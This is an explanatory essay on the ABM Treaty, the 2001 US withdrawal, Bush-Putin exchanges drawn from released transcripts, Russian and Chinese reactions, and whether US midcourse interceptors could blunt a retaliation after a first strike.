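# US missile defense, the ABM Treaty withdrawal and the assurances that Russia and China rejected

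## What did the ABM Treaty limit, and why?

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up the right to defend its whole territory against the other's long-range nuclear missiles. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on May 26, 1972, and it entered into force on October 3, according to the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972). It held for almost thirty years. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw. His Secretary of State, Colin Powell, said the new American defenses were directed at "irresponsible" rogue states and not at Moscow or Beijing, as Wade Boese reported in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*. (Rogue states was the American label for hostile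 states with few missiles, chiefly North Korea and Iran.) Over the next 25 years Russia and China still came to treat those defenses as a threat to their own nuclear forces, for reasons that go back to the thinking behind the treaty.

### The vocabulary of deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works through the threat of retaliation, so it depends on how much of a country's arsenal would survive an enemy's attack. US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967), in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, said this required the ability to do unacceptable damage to an attacker "even after absorbing a surprise first strike", which is called a second-strike capability. The clearest American example at the time was a fleet of 41 Polaris submarines with 656 missile launchers. Most of the submarines were under the sea at any time, where an attacker would struggle to find them.

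A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can launch them. To disarm the United States in 1967, the Soviet Union would have had to destroy those submarines, 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and about 600 bombers, some 40 percent of which were on high alert. McNamara judged that the Soviets would not be able to do this for the foreseeable future. He believed that they were probably not even trying, but he called Soviet intentions irrelevant "in a sense", because the United States would build its forces to survive the worst plausible case.

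Counterforce is the targeting of an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. McNamara promoted a version of it in 1962, when he said in Ann Arbor, Michigan, that the goal in a nuclear war should be "destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian population" (*McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*, 2011). Counterforce is more humane in one respect, but a missile accurate enough to hit a silo in retaliation can also hit it in a first strike, while the enemy's missile is still inside.

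Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. A silo missile with ten warheads weakens that stability because one incoming warhead can destroy all ten. The attacker therefore has a reason to strike early, and the owner has a reason to launch before the strike lands. Spreading the ten warheads over ten missiles removes most of these incentives. In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to negotiate along these lines. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* records a shared emphasis on "removing incentives for a nuclear first strike" and on putting fewer warheads on each missile or bomber.

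Mutual vulnerability is the condition in which each side's retaliation can destroy the other, whether or not either government acknowledges it. McNamara estimated that 400 of the more than 2,200 weapons in America's alert forces would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. In *Remarks by President Bill Clinton On National Missile Defense*, from September 2000, a decade after the Cold War, Clinton still described the American and Russian arsenals as able to "devastate each other".

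### Why agree to stay open to attack?

The case against missile defense is that a system too weak to stop a full attack can still protect a country that strikes first from retaliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has 1,000 missiles and one side builds a defense that can stop 50. Against a full attack the defense is nearly worthless, since 950 missiles still arrive. But if the defended side strikes first and destroys 960 of its enemy's missiles, only 40 are left to retaliate, and the defense can stop all of them.

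Arms control theorists called that weakened reply a "ragged" retaliation, according to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of superpower arms control. Zhao and Stefanovich (2023) write in *Missile Defense and the Strategic Relationship* that China, too, has long feared a comprehensive American first strike followed by interception of whatever Chinese missiles survived.

A government that expects to face such a combination has reason to launch early in a crisis, while it still has missiles, and to build more of them in peacetime. McNamara made the peacetime argument to President Lyndon Johnson in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. He predicted that the Soviet Union would have to respond to an American ABM deployment with more offensive weapons. Both sides would then have spent a great deal without lowering the risk of a Soviet attack or meaningfully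 reducing the damage from one.

At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, he argued to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that a purely defensive weapon could make war more likely. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by the argument. The idea was not obvious, and the Soviet Union was deploying an ABM system of its own at the time. Five years later, Kosygin's government signed the ABM Treaty, which was based on that idea.

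According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, officials across the US government widely agreed in the 1960s that an ABM system could not fully defend the country. This made the treaty's limits easier to accept, because the United States was giving up less than the text suggests.

In September 1967, McNamara nonetheless announced that the United States would build an ABM system oriented against China. In the same speech, he warned of a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" and said that the deployment made an arms agreement with the Soviet Union no less urgent (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). The United States was therefore claiming that its defenses were meant for a country other than the Soviet Union before the ABM Treaty existed.

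Some analysts doubt that limits on defense restrained the missile race. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research institute, quotes a senior Soviet military official who thought the treaty had allowed Moscow a considerably larger offensive arsenal than it would otherwise have had. By this reasoning, the treaty spared the Soviet Union an expensive contest in missile defense, where the United States led, and Moscow could put the resources into intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) instead. *Negotiating Primacy* questions whether a wish for strategic stability drove American arms control.

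The Soviet official and McNamara were both guessing what would have happened in the 1970s without the treaty, and nobody can test which of them was right. The doubts about American motives are harder to set aside, but they don't weaken the argument that a missile defense could stop the ragged retaliation left after a first strike. A rival that accepts this argument will fear a defense even if Washington signed the treaty for other reasons.

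### The terms

The two governments said in the preamble that limits on ABM systems would be "a substantial factor" in slowing the race to build offensive missiles and would lower the risk of nuclear war. Article I barred each of them from defending its whole territory with ABM systems or laying the groundwork to do so. Article III made exceptions for each side's national capital and one field of ICBM silos. Each site could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles within a radius of 150 kilometers. The exception for silos fits the theory well, since interceptors around a silo field help a country's retaliatory force survive but do little to protect its cities.

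Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol on July 3, 1974, that cut each country's allowance to one missile defense site. It came into force on May 24, 1976, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1977). The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept one at a missile silo field in Grand Forks, North Dakota, where it ran the system only briefly.

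Much of the remaining text deals with how quickly a country could expand from its one permitted site to a national defense:

- Neither side could develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land (Article V).
- Neither could build launchers that fire more than one interceptor at a time, or systems for rapid reloading (also Article V).
- Neither could give other missiles or radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, and new early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the national territory and face outward (Article VI).
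- Neither could transfer ABM systems to other states or deploy them abroad (Article IX).

Together, these clauses gave each side time to respond if the other decided to break out of the treaty, because doing so would first have required a good deal of visible construction. Article XII barred each side from interfering with the other's "national technical means of verification", which in practice meant satellites and other remote sensors, and a joint commission heard complaints.

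The treaty had no end date, but under Article XV either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests". It had to say what the events were but did not have to persuade the other side that they were extraordinary, so the limit lasted only as long as both governments wanted it.

### What had changed by the late 1990s

Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) reports that in October 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said he was ready to discuss non-nuclear missile defenses with Washington, the first time Moscow had agreed to talk about a system that would violate the treaty. The Soviet Union dissolved later that year. Attention in Washington moved to smaller states. North Korea launched a long-range rocket on August 31, 1998, and in 1999 the House Armed Services Committee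 warned that missile threats from North Korea or Iran might emerge sooner than US intelligence expected.

Congress then passed the short *National Missile Defense Act of 1999* (1999), which made it US policy to deploy, as soon as technologically possible, a defense of US territory against "limited ballistic missile attack (whether accidental, unauthorized, or deliberate)". In his *Statement on Signing the National Missile Defense Act of 1999*, Clinton (1999) spoke of the danger from "rogue nations" and insisted that he had not yet decided to deploy anything. The Act itself does not list any enemies. Russia and China were then the only two states with ICBMs that could hit the continental United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Says No to NMD As Program Lags*. An accidental or unauthorized launch of such a missile could therefore have come only from one of them,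 so the law was never purely about rogue states, although a defense against a stray Russian missile would fall far short of a defense against Russia's arsenal.

### Clinton's attempt to amend the treaty

Any national missile defense, even a small one, would have violated Article I, and Clinton preferred to amend the treaty rather than leave it. In January 2000, his negotiators gave Russian negotiators in Geneva a draft protocol and a set of talking points. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists obtained a Russian version in Moscow and published a translation that April. The US government neither confirmed nor denied that the documents were genuine, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Draft Protocol to the ABM Treaty and Associated 'Talking Points'* (2000).

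The draft would have let each country defend its national territory with up to 100 interceptors in one region. The treaty already allowed 100 interceptors at one site, but not for national defense. Each side could also have used its existing early-warning radars to support the interceptors and built one more ABM radar anywhere on its territory. In return, the United States offered annual exchanges of data, advance notice of tests and short-notice inspections.

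In talking points that appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *NMD Protocol* (2000), American negotiators fairly summarized the argument about a first strike followed by a shield, but claimed it was "simply inapplicable" to a system this small. Even after a surprise American attack, they said, Russia could deliver at least a few hundred warheads, and the defense could stop a few dozen at best. They added that Russia kept its arsenal on constant alert and would probably launch on warning, before the American warheads arrived, in which case it would send about a thousand. The American case that Russia could feel safe therefore depended partly on Russia keeping its missiles ready to fire within minutes.

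Another weakness of the offer was that Russia would have been agreeing to a ceiling that Washington already planned to raise. Either side could demand new negotiations on "more effective" defenses after March 1, 2001. In an attached statement, the United States said it expected the North Korean and Iranian threat to grow and would then need more interceptors, more radars and a second region. Boese (2000), in *Leaked Documents Detail U.S. ABM Strategy*, put the eventual plan at 250 interceptors, while the talking points gave "200 or so".

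Russia rejected the proposal. Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov said in April 2000 that further nuclear disarmament talks required the treaty to remain unchanged, and President Vladimir Putin threatened to leave every arms control treaty if the United States left this one. Twenty-five Republican senators, including the majority leader, also objected. They wrote to Clinton that they opposed offering Russia a new legally binding accord in exchange for its consent, and that one site could not protect the country. Jesse Helms, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, warned the Russians not to assume that the promises of a "lame-duck administration" would bind the next one. Russian negotiators therefore had reason to doubt that any limit Clinton signed would outlast his presidency.

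At a Moscow summit in June 2000, Putin agreed with Clinton that missile proliferation had created new threats that might require amending the treaty, but no amendment followed. On September 1, Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor. Two of the three intercept tests so far had failed, and he said he lacked confidence in the system as a whole. He also acknowledged Moscow's fear that "this system or some future incarnation of it" could threaten Russia's deterrent.

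American negotiators could count the interceptors planned for Alaska and show that Russia would overwhelm them. Future versions of the system were harder to address, because the negotiators could not show what a later president would build, and their own papers predicted a larger system. Bush inherited the program and the problem of convincing rivals that the United States was building its growing defenses against someone else.

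## What did Washington promise in 2001, and how was it received?

On May 1, 2001, Bush said at the National Defense University in Washington that the United States had to move beyond the ABM Treaty. He wanted to build defenses against missiles from rogue states while reducing the American nuclear arsenal. He had spoken to Putin by phone that morning, according to the George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Inventory for FOIA Request NW 78134* (2025).

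Clinton had asked Russia to amend the treaty to allow one small system. Bush wanted no treaty limits at all, a position conservatives in Washington had argued for years. In 1995 a study group at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, recommended that the United States overturn the treaty. At a Heritage event transcribed in *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*, the host recalled that people had thought "we were out of our minds" to expect that to happen. He introduced Robert Joseph, a former member of Bush's National Security Council staff, as one of the people closely involved in the decision to withdraw.

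Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, recalled that Washington had repeatedly proposed that both countries leave the treaty together and that Russia had refused each time. The two presidents also discussed another alternative, keeping the treaty but loosening its rules on testing, until a month before Bush gave notice.

### What the presidents said in private

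Bush and Putin's conversations stayed secret until December 2025. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organization at George Washington University, had sued for the transcripts after the Bush library estimated that reviewing them would take about 12 years. The Archive published more of them in January 2026 in *The Bush-Putin Transcripts* (2026).

American officials took these notes. The library has not finished processing the classified records, and its list has no conversation between November 13 and December 19, 2001. That gap includes the presidents' talks at Bush's Texas ranch in mid-November and the days around the withdrawal.

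Bush and Putin first met on June 16, 2001, at Brdo Castle in Slovenia. According to the White House's *Restricted Meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin* (2001), Putin raised the ABM Treaty by asking what it prevented the United States from doing. He suggested that specialists from both countries meet to work out how it hampered the American program.

Bush's answer was mostly political. He said the treaty "codifies hostility, not stability" and that the new defenses were not "Star Wars", the nickname for President Ronald Reagan's 1980s plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. His one technical example was interception soon after launch, an idea that Putin himself had raised and that Bush said the treaty prevented. Bush had a point, because an interceptor has to start near the launch site to hit a missile that is still climbing. Against North Korea, that would probably mean using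 a ship, an aircraft or a base in another country, and Articles V and IX ruled out all of them.

Putin told Bush that he had visited North Korea because Washington was using that country's missile program "as an excuse to abrogate the ABM Treaty". But he did not argue that American interceptors would endanger Russia. When Bush said that the threat was no longer a clash between their two countries, Putin replied that he had never considered the United States a threat, even during the Cold War. That claim is hard to take at face value from a former Soviet intelligence officer who wanted American help with trade and with joining the World Trade Organization. In the meeting, he complained more sharply about NATO, which was taking in new members while Russia had no say.

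Putin was firmer in public. At the press conference in Slovenia, he called the treaty a "cornerstone" of modern security arrangements, as the journal Disarmament Diplomacy recorded. Soon afterwards, he told American reporters how Russia might respond if the United States deployed its defenses. The Jamestown Foundation, a research organization in Washington, noted that Russian officers had made all of these threats before, and it saw their repetition as a sign of hard bargaining.

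Putin also told the reporters that the two governments should first discuss whether serious missile threats existed, then decide which technologies could counter them, and only then ask which parts of the treaty stood in the way. Under this procedure the United States would have had to justify each change to the treaty before Russia considered it, but Bush had already decided that the treaty was the problem.

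### Why looser testing rules failed

After the terrorist attacks of September 11, Bush said the case for calling the treaty outdated was stronger than it had been on September 10. The hijackers had used airliners, which missile interceptors could not have stopped, so his argument concerned what terrorists or their state backers might do next. The attacks also changed relations with Moscow, because Putin helped the American campaign in Afghanistan. In October, the Jamestown Foundation's *Missile defense re-emerges briefly from shadow of antiterror war* reported hints that Moscow might now settle. If Russia could not stop the American program, it could use the new friendship to get the best terms available.

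On October 21, the day Bush and Putin met in Shanghai, Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said the administration would not let an "outmoded" treaty constrain its tests. She expected a move "fairly soon", the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported. Administration sources told the newspaper that Bush had prepared for the meeting in part by working on how to present Putin with a precise deadline.

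Bush made his most specific offer by telephone on November 8. In the White House's *Telcon with President Putin of Russia* (2001), he gave Putin two options:

- Russia could agree that the United States might test "freely and without any restrictions". Washington would then share information with Moscow and stay in the treaty "for a period of time".
- If Russia could not agree, Bush would withdraw at a later date and start testing six months after giving notice. The two governments would go on looking for an agreement in the meantime.

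He promised that in either case he would not embarrass Putin during his coming visit to the United States.

Earlier in the call, Putin had said that the existing treaty should allow for "needed flexibility". When Bush set out these options, Putin's reply was friendly but vague. He said he would think about them and that there were "nuances" in the Russian position that he wanted to explain in person.

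Flexible testing differed greatly from free testing because much of the treaty's value to Russia lay in the warning time that Article V's testing bans provided. Unrestricted tests would have made that article meaningless while the treaty stayed formally in force, and Bush did not say how long it would stay in force. The United States would have tested whatever it liked whether Putin accepted the offer or refused it. Accepting would have given him information and some delay but required Russia to formally agree to the change, while refusing left the responsibility with Washington. The transcripts do not record his reasons, but this calculation would explain why he never took the offer.

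It is also doubtful that the United States needed to test without the treaty's limits so soon. The American program had stayed within the treaty until then. Lisbeth Gronlund, a physicist who spoke at an Arms Control Association briefing after the announcement, argued that withdrawal was unnecessary in the near future because the technology was still immature. Bush and his advisers insisted that the treaty stood in the way of a robust testing program and of deployment. They were clearly right about deployment, since Article I prohibited any national missile defense.

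When Putin came to Washington on November 13, the treaty took up little of an hour-long meeting in the Cabinet Room. He said he wanted a decision that both countries could accept and called "enhanced trust" the most important part of the relationship, according to the White House's *Expanded Meeting with Vladimir Putin, President of the Russian Federation* (2001). When he asked whether the United States would resume nuclear testing, Bush said he had no plans to but might decide differently in ten years. They spent most of the hour on Afghanistan, where the Taliban had just abandoned Kabul. Bush called Putin the type of person he would like to have "in the foxhole" with him.

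### The assurance of December 13

Exactly one month later, Bush announced the withdrawal in the White House Rose Garden. The United States sent formal notice to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2001) said the treaty hindered the government from protecting Americans against "future terrorist or rogue state missile attacks".

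He then argued that Russia had no reason to fear them. The Soviet Union was gone, he said, and so was the hostility that had led both countries to keep thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. The greatest threats to the two countries no longer came "from each other or other big powers in the world". He said he and Putin had agreed that the withdrawal would not "in any way, undermine our new relationship or Russian security".

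Bush also repeated a pledge, first made in November, to reduce the American arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 "operationally deployed" strategic warheads, meaning those ready for use on missiles or at bomber bases. The pledge supported his other assurances, because a government preparing to disarm Russia in a first strike would be unlikely to give up so many of the weapons it would need.

These assurances all concerned American intentions and offensive weapons. Bush set no limit on the defenses, whereas Clinton's negotiators had offered to limit them to 100 interceptors in one region, with inspections. A limit would have conflicted with Bush's reason for leaving the treaty, which was to gain "the freedom and the flexibility" to build whatever worked. Russia therefore had to judge the future system by what Bush said it was for.

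### Putin's reply

Putin responded the same day in a televised address. The American step had not surprised Russia, he said, but "we consider it a mistake". He noted that the treaty allowed either party to leave under extraordinary circumstances, and he did not accuse the United States of breaking it. Then he turned to Russian security:

Putin said that Russia, "like the United States and unlike other nuclear powers", had long had an effective means of penetrating missile defenses. He could therefore say "with full certainty" that Bush's decision "does not threaten Russia’s national security".

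Putin defended his refusal to join the United States in leaving the ABM Treaty and warned against a "legal vacuum" in strategic stability. He called for further nuclear cuts that were "radical, irreversible and verifiable", and proposed a level of 1,500 to 2,200 warheads for each country, close to Bush's figure.

In the White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001), issued the same day, the press secretary welcomed Putin's remarks and said "We agree with President Putin" that the decision posed no threat to Russia. The statement omitted his reason for thinking so and his description of the decision as a "mistake".

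Bush and Putin both thought Russia was safe, but for different reasons. Bush thought so because the United States was no longer Russia's enemy and was building defenses against someone else, while Putin thought so because Russia's missiles could get through. Putin's reasoning did not depend on believing Bush, but it would fail if American defenses became good enough, or Russian missiles few enough, for the defenses to stop a retaliation. He had agreed that one decision in 2001 was harmless, but not that their purpose would always make American defenses harmless.

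Bush may have based his claim that Putin agreed with him on more than this public statement. The released conversations from before the announcement contain no such agreement, but the two had also talked at the ranch in November, and the library's list includes no transcript of that visit.

Other Russians were angrier. PBS (2001) quoted one critic as saying that the withdrawal was "worse than a crime, it's an error", a line he credited to the French statesman Talleyrand. He complained that Washington had used Russia's "enormous help" in Afghanistan and then announced that it was leaving the treaty. In the United States, Senator Carl Levin, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, predicted an "action-reaction cycle" in offensive and defensive weapons, much as McNamara had in 1967. The official Russian reaction was still mild. According to NTI's *Bush Putin Summit*, the Bush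 administration had prepared for this by stressing friendship and playing down arms control at the November summit.

Putin's mild response had other causes besides confidence in Russian missiles. He could not stop the withdrawal, and he wanted other things from Washington. In April 2002 he asked Bush to add a day to a European trip so that they could sign the documents creating a NATO-Russia Council, which he said would "reduce the tension and pressure in my country". Meduza's *‘We speak of our friendship’*, a summary of eight of the transcripts by an independent Russian news outlet, describes the two men discussing terrorists in Georgia in June 2002 and the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. It mentions no discussion of missile defense after November 2001. Putin seems to have decided that a quarrel over interceptors that did not yet exist was not worth having. That decision was easier to reverse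 than a belief in American good faith would have been, and by 2007 Bush was telling Putin that he had not realized "the harshness of your reaction" to the system.

### China's position

Putin's explanation gave Beijing no reassurance. He had said that only Russia and the United States could penetrate missile defenses, which left China among the "other nuclear powers" that could not. China had about 20 missiles able to reach the continental United States, and Clinton's negotiators had thought that even their limited system might stop a few dozen warheads.

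China had benefited from the treaty's limits on American defenses, but it had never been a party, so it received no notice of withdrawal and had no formal standing to object. The offer of deep cuts also meant less to China, since 1,700 American warheads would still have outnumbered its own arsenal many times over. That left the American assurances about the purpose of the defenses. Powell said that they were not directed at Beijing, and Bush said that big powers were no longer among the greatest threats.

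Bush was less relaxed about China in private. "In 50 years, China could become a big problem", he told Putin in Slovenia, and Putin later said he had written the remark down. In another of the released conversations, Bush called China "the biggest long term problem for both of us". In Slovenia he was urging Russia to side with the West and did not connect his remark to missile defense, so it does not show that he secretly meant the interceptors for China. But while he was telling Russia it was not an enemy, he thought China might become a rival, perhaps within the lifetime of the system he was planning.

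Beijing's public response in December 2001 was restrained. Its foreign ministry expressed concern and stressed the value of existing arms control agreements, but did not threaten any particular countermeasure. Speakers at the Arms Control Association's briefing warned that the withdrawal might encourage China to modernize its nuclear weapons faster and enlarge its small force.

### The Moscow Treaty and the order to deploy

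Putin got the cuts in writing. On March 27, 2002, Bush told him that the negotiators were making good progress and that Washington had discussed Putin's concerns about the "response force", according to the White House's *Telcon with President of Russia* (2002). The term apparently referred to warheads that the Pentagon would take off missiles and bombers but keep in reserve, so that it could put them back later.

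The two presidents signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty, on May 24. It limited each country to 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, a level Bush had already chosen for the United States. Neither country had to destroy the warheads it removed, and the treaty had no inspection system of its own, so Putin won a legal commitment but not the "irreversible and verifiable" cuts he had asked for. The treaty did not limit missile defenses.

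The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect on June 13, 2002. The next day, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. START II had never entered into force, partly because Russia's parliament had made its approval conditional on the survival of the ABM Treaty. Giving it up was therefore a much smaller step than leaving every arms control treaty, as Putin had threatened to do in 2000.

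Russia's first concrete response to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was to keep its ten-warhead missiles, which it was now free to do. These missiles offered a cheap way to overwhelm a defense, but they also made both countries somewhat less safe in a crisis because missiles of this kind create the strongest incentive to strike early.

On December 17, 2002, Bush announced that the United States would begin deploying a national missile defense in 2004, with its first long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. Putin's confidence now depended on how many interceptors Washington built and how well they worked, and no agreement limited either.

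## Could the interceptors have stopped a Russian or Chinese retaliation?

The interceptors that Bush ordered in 2002 would have made almost no difference against a full Russian attack, as American officials often said. But Moscow and Beijing worried about a smaller retaliation, launched with whatever survived an American first strike. Russians feared that the defenses would "mop up" those surviving missiles, as the Carnegie Endowment (2017) put it. Whether the interceptors could do so depends mostly on how many missiles would survive and how well an interceptor can find a warhead in space.

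### How a midcourse interception works

A long-range missile burns its engines for only a few minutes. Its warhead then coasts through space for most of the half-hour journey and re-enters the atmosphere near its target. The American homeland system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, is designed to hit the warhead during this coasting, or "midcourse", phase.

The defense first has to detect the launch. Sankaran writes in *Missile Defense Against Iran Without Threatening Russia* that a missile needs nearly 30 seconds to rise above the clouds, where early-warning satellites can recognize it. Radars then track it, and computers predict a point where an interceptor could meet it. These steps can take another couple of minutes, depending on where the radars are.

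The interceptor is a large rocket with a very small payload. Lewis and Postol, in *European Missile Defense*, put the weight of the model planned for Poland at about 21,500 kilograms, including a 70-kilogram "kill vehicle" at the top. Once released, the kill vehicle uses its own sensors to steer toward the target. It carries no explosive and destroys the warhead by colliding with it at very high speed.

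Decoys are the main difficulty. In space, no air slows light objects, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Lewis and Postol believed that decoys resembling basketball-sized balloons could readily defeat the American system. A high-resolution radar can make out details of 20 to 30 centimeters, which is enough to pick out an undisguised warhead. But an attacker who expects interceptors will disguise the warhead, for instance by putting it inside a balloon too. Lewis and Postol (2008), in *The European missile defense folly*, also listed low-powered jammers among the cheap countermeasures.

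Dvorkin, Lewis and colleagues (2007), two Russian and two American specialists, noted that both superpowers had worked on such devices since at least the 1960s and that all modern Russian missiles carry them. This supports Putin's statement in December 2001 that Russia could penetrate missile defenses.

### The system and its tests

The homeland force is usually put at 44 interceptors, with 40 in Alaska and four in California. They have hit their targets in only a little over half of the intercept tests since 1999.

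The later tests were more demanding than the early ones. In 2017 the Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon office that builds these systems, fired an interceptor at an ICBM-class target for the first time, according to Defense Daily's *MDA Successfully Conducts First Test of GBI Against ICBM-Style Target*. In March 2019 it fired two interceptors at a single target launched from the Marshall Islands, more than 4,000 miles away, according to Shephard Media's *US successfully tests anti-ICBM system* (2019). The first destroyed the mock warhead. The second scanned the debris and other remaining objects and detected no other warhead, according to Janes' *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*. In December 2023 the agency hit an intermediate-range target with an interceptor without igniting its third stage. Janes reported that this option lets the system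 engage missiles across a wider area.

In November 2020 the US Navy destroyed an ICBM-class target with the SM-3 Block IIA, a smaller, ship-launched interceptor. The Navy had bought the SM-3 to use against shorter-range missiles. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* says that Aegis, the ship-based system, covers a much smaller area against ICBMs than the interceptors in Alaska and California do. But the test gave foreign planners a second type of interceptor to account for, one that ships can move to new positions.

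### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation shows why the same 44 interceptors can look harmless or dangerous. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of the system's real performance.

Suppose a defender has D interceptors and fires k at each warhead, and each shot has probability p of hitting. The defender can engage D/k warheads and will stop each with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 44 interceptors, four shots per warhead and a 50 percent chance per shot, the defender can engage 11 warheads and has about a 94 percent chance of stopping each.

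Suppose Russia fires 1,550 warheads, which was each country's limit under the 2010 New START treaty, according to CSBA's *Rethinking Armageddon*. The defender would stop about ten, and about 1,540 would arrive. But if an American first strike had left Russia with only five warheads, the chance that none got through would be 0.94 to the fifth power, or about 72 percent.

This result assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently of the others and that the attacker uses no decoys. It also assumes that the defender keeps firing four interceptors per warhead, although with only five warheads to stop it could fire everything it had. Changing these assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

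| Surviving warheads | Assumptions | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Four independent shots at each | 72% |
| 5 | All 44 interceptors fired, independent shots | 99% |
| 5 | The four shots at each warhead all hit or all miss together | 3% |
| 5 | Nine perfect decoys per warhead, one shot at each of 44 objects | Under 2% |
| 20 | All 44 interceptors fired, no decoys | Under 1% |

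The third row matters because the interceptors share designs and software and rely on the same radars. If one kill vehicle steers toward a balloon instead of the warhead, the next three may well do the same, and four shots are then no better than one. Decoys also use up interceptors. One perfect decoy per warhead would leave the 72 percent unchanged, since 40 interceptors can cover ten objects four times each. With nine decoys per warhead, there would be 50 objects, more than the number of interceptors.

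An American president could also read the 72 percent as a 28 percent chance of losing at least one city, which is a strong reason not to attack, while a Russian general could read it as meaning that his country's retaliation would probably fail completely. In a letter in Lantis, Sauer and colleagues' *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (2007), the political scientist Tom Sauer supported the president's reading, arguing that one accurate, invulnerable weapon is enough to deter. But a weapon that an interceptor might stop is not invulnerable, so even by Sauer's standard a country facing missile defenses needs more than one surviving weapon.

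### How much would survive a first strike?

The United States would first have to destroy almost all of Russia's arsenal to leave it with five warheads. In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) argued that the United States was close to being able to do this. (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, a common name for mutual vulnerability.) Using a simple model of a nuclear exchange, they found that a surprise American attack could conceivably destroy all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons.

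Their case rested on the peacetime condition of Russia's forces. They said Russia's mobile missiles rarely left their garrisons, its submarines were usually in port, and its early-warning radars had a gap facing the Pacific. The United States had meanwhile put more powerful warheads on its submarine missiles and improved the guidance of its land-based ones. In a companion article in *Foreign Affairs*, they argued that a US first strike would leave so few missiles that a small or unreliable defense might well stop them.

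In *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, criticized the article. He thought that up to a quarter of the mobile missiles might be in the field in normal times and saw no evidence that the number was ever zero. He argued that the radar gap was smaller than it looked and that missiles fired from the Pacific could not reach every target a first strike had to destroy. He mainly objected to the idea of an attack without warning, because Soviet and Russian planners had always expected a period of tension first, during which they could send missiles into the countryside and put their command system on alert.

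Lieber and Press replied on Podvig's website that experts had told them that at times all the mobile missiles were in their garrisons. They argued that the United States could get around the radar problem by using submarines against targets east of Moscow and stealth bombers and cruise missiles against those in the west. They agreed, however, that an attack out of nowhere was very unlikely and that Russia could make its forces safer by putting them on alert. Their article had said that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal would probably fail.

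Given that concession, their finding applies only if Russia is taken completely by surprise. Even then, missile defense is useful only if the attack works almost perfectly. If 20 warheads survived, four or five would reach American cities on average under the assumptions of the illustration above, even if Russia used no decoys.

Lieber and Press still thought the vulnerability was dangerous. A country with exposed forces would want to disperse them early in a crisis, and American observers might take the dispersal for preparations to attack. The United States would then be tempted to strike first, even if no one in Washington had planned to.

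### Could interceptors in Poland catch Russian missiles?

The most technical public argument about the American assurances concerned the Bush administration's plan to put ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to defend against Iran. Lieutenant General Henry Obering, the director of the Missile Defense Agency, said the interceptors were too slow to threaten Russian missiles flying toward the United States. Satellite Today (2007) quoted him as saying, "We're in a tail chase from Poland." He also pointed out that ten interceptors could not counter hundreds of ICBMs.

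George Lewis and Theodore Postol, two American physicists who doubted that missile defense worked at all, disputed the claim about speed. They calculated that the interceptor, because its kill vehicle was so light, would fly about 40 percent faster than a Russian ICBM and could catch it from behind. In their analysis, with early tracking from the Czech radar, the interceptor could reach essentially all Russian ICBMs launched at the continental United States from west of the Urals. Their hardest case was the base at Vypolzovo, about 340 kilometers northwest of Moscow.

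The two sides assumed different speeds for the interceptor and the missile. SpaceNews reported that the agency's slides showed the interceptor at 5.4 kilometers per second and the Russian missile at 5.8. Postol thought the interceptor would reach 7.7 to 8.3 and the missile only 5.1. Obering called Postol's calculations "flat wrong" and suggested they came from old projections.

The Missile Defense Agency replied formally in *MDA Response to “Physicists Challenge U.S. Missile Claims”* (2007). It claimed to be "encouraged" that Postol now seemed to think missile defense could work against very advanced weapons. It said its own figures came from flight tests, while his ignored the time needed to detect and track a missile and work out where to aim. The one-paragraph reply did not include the flight data, so outsiders could not check it.

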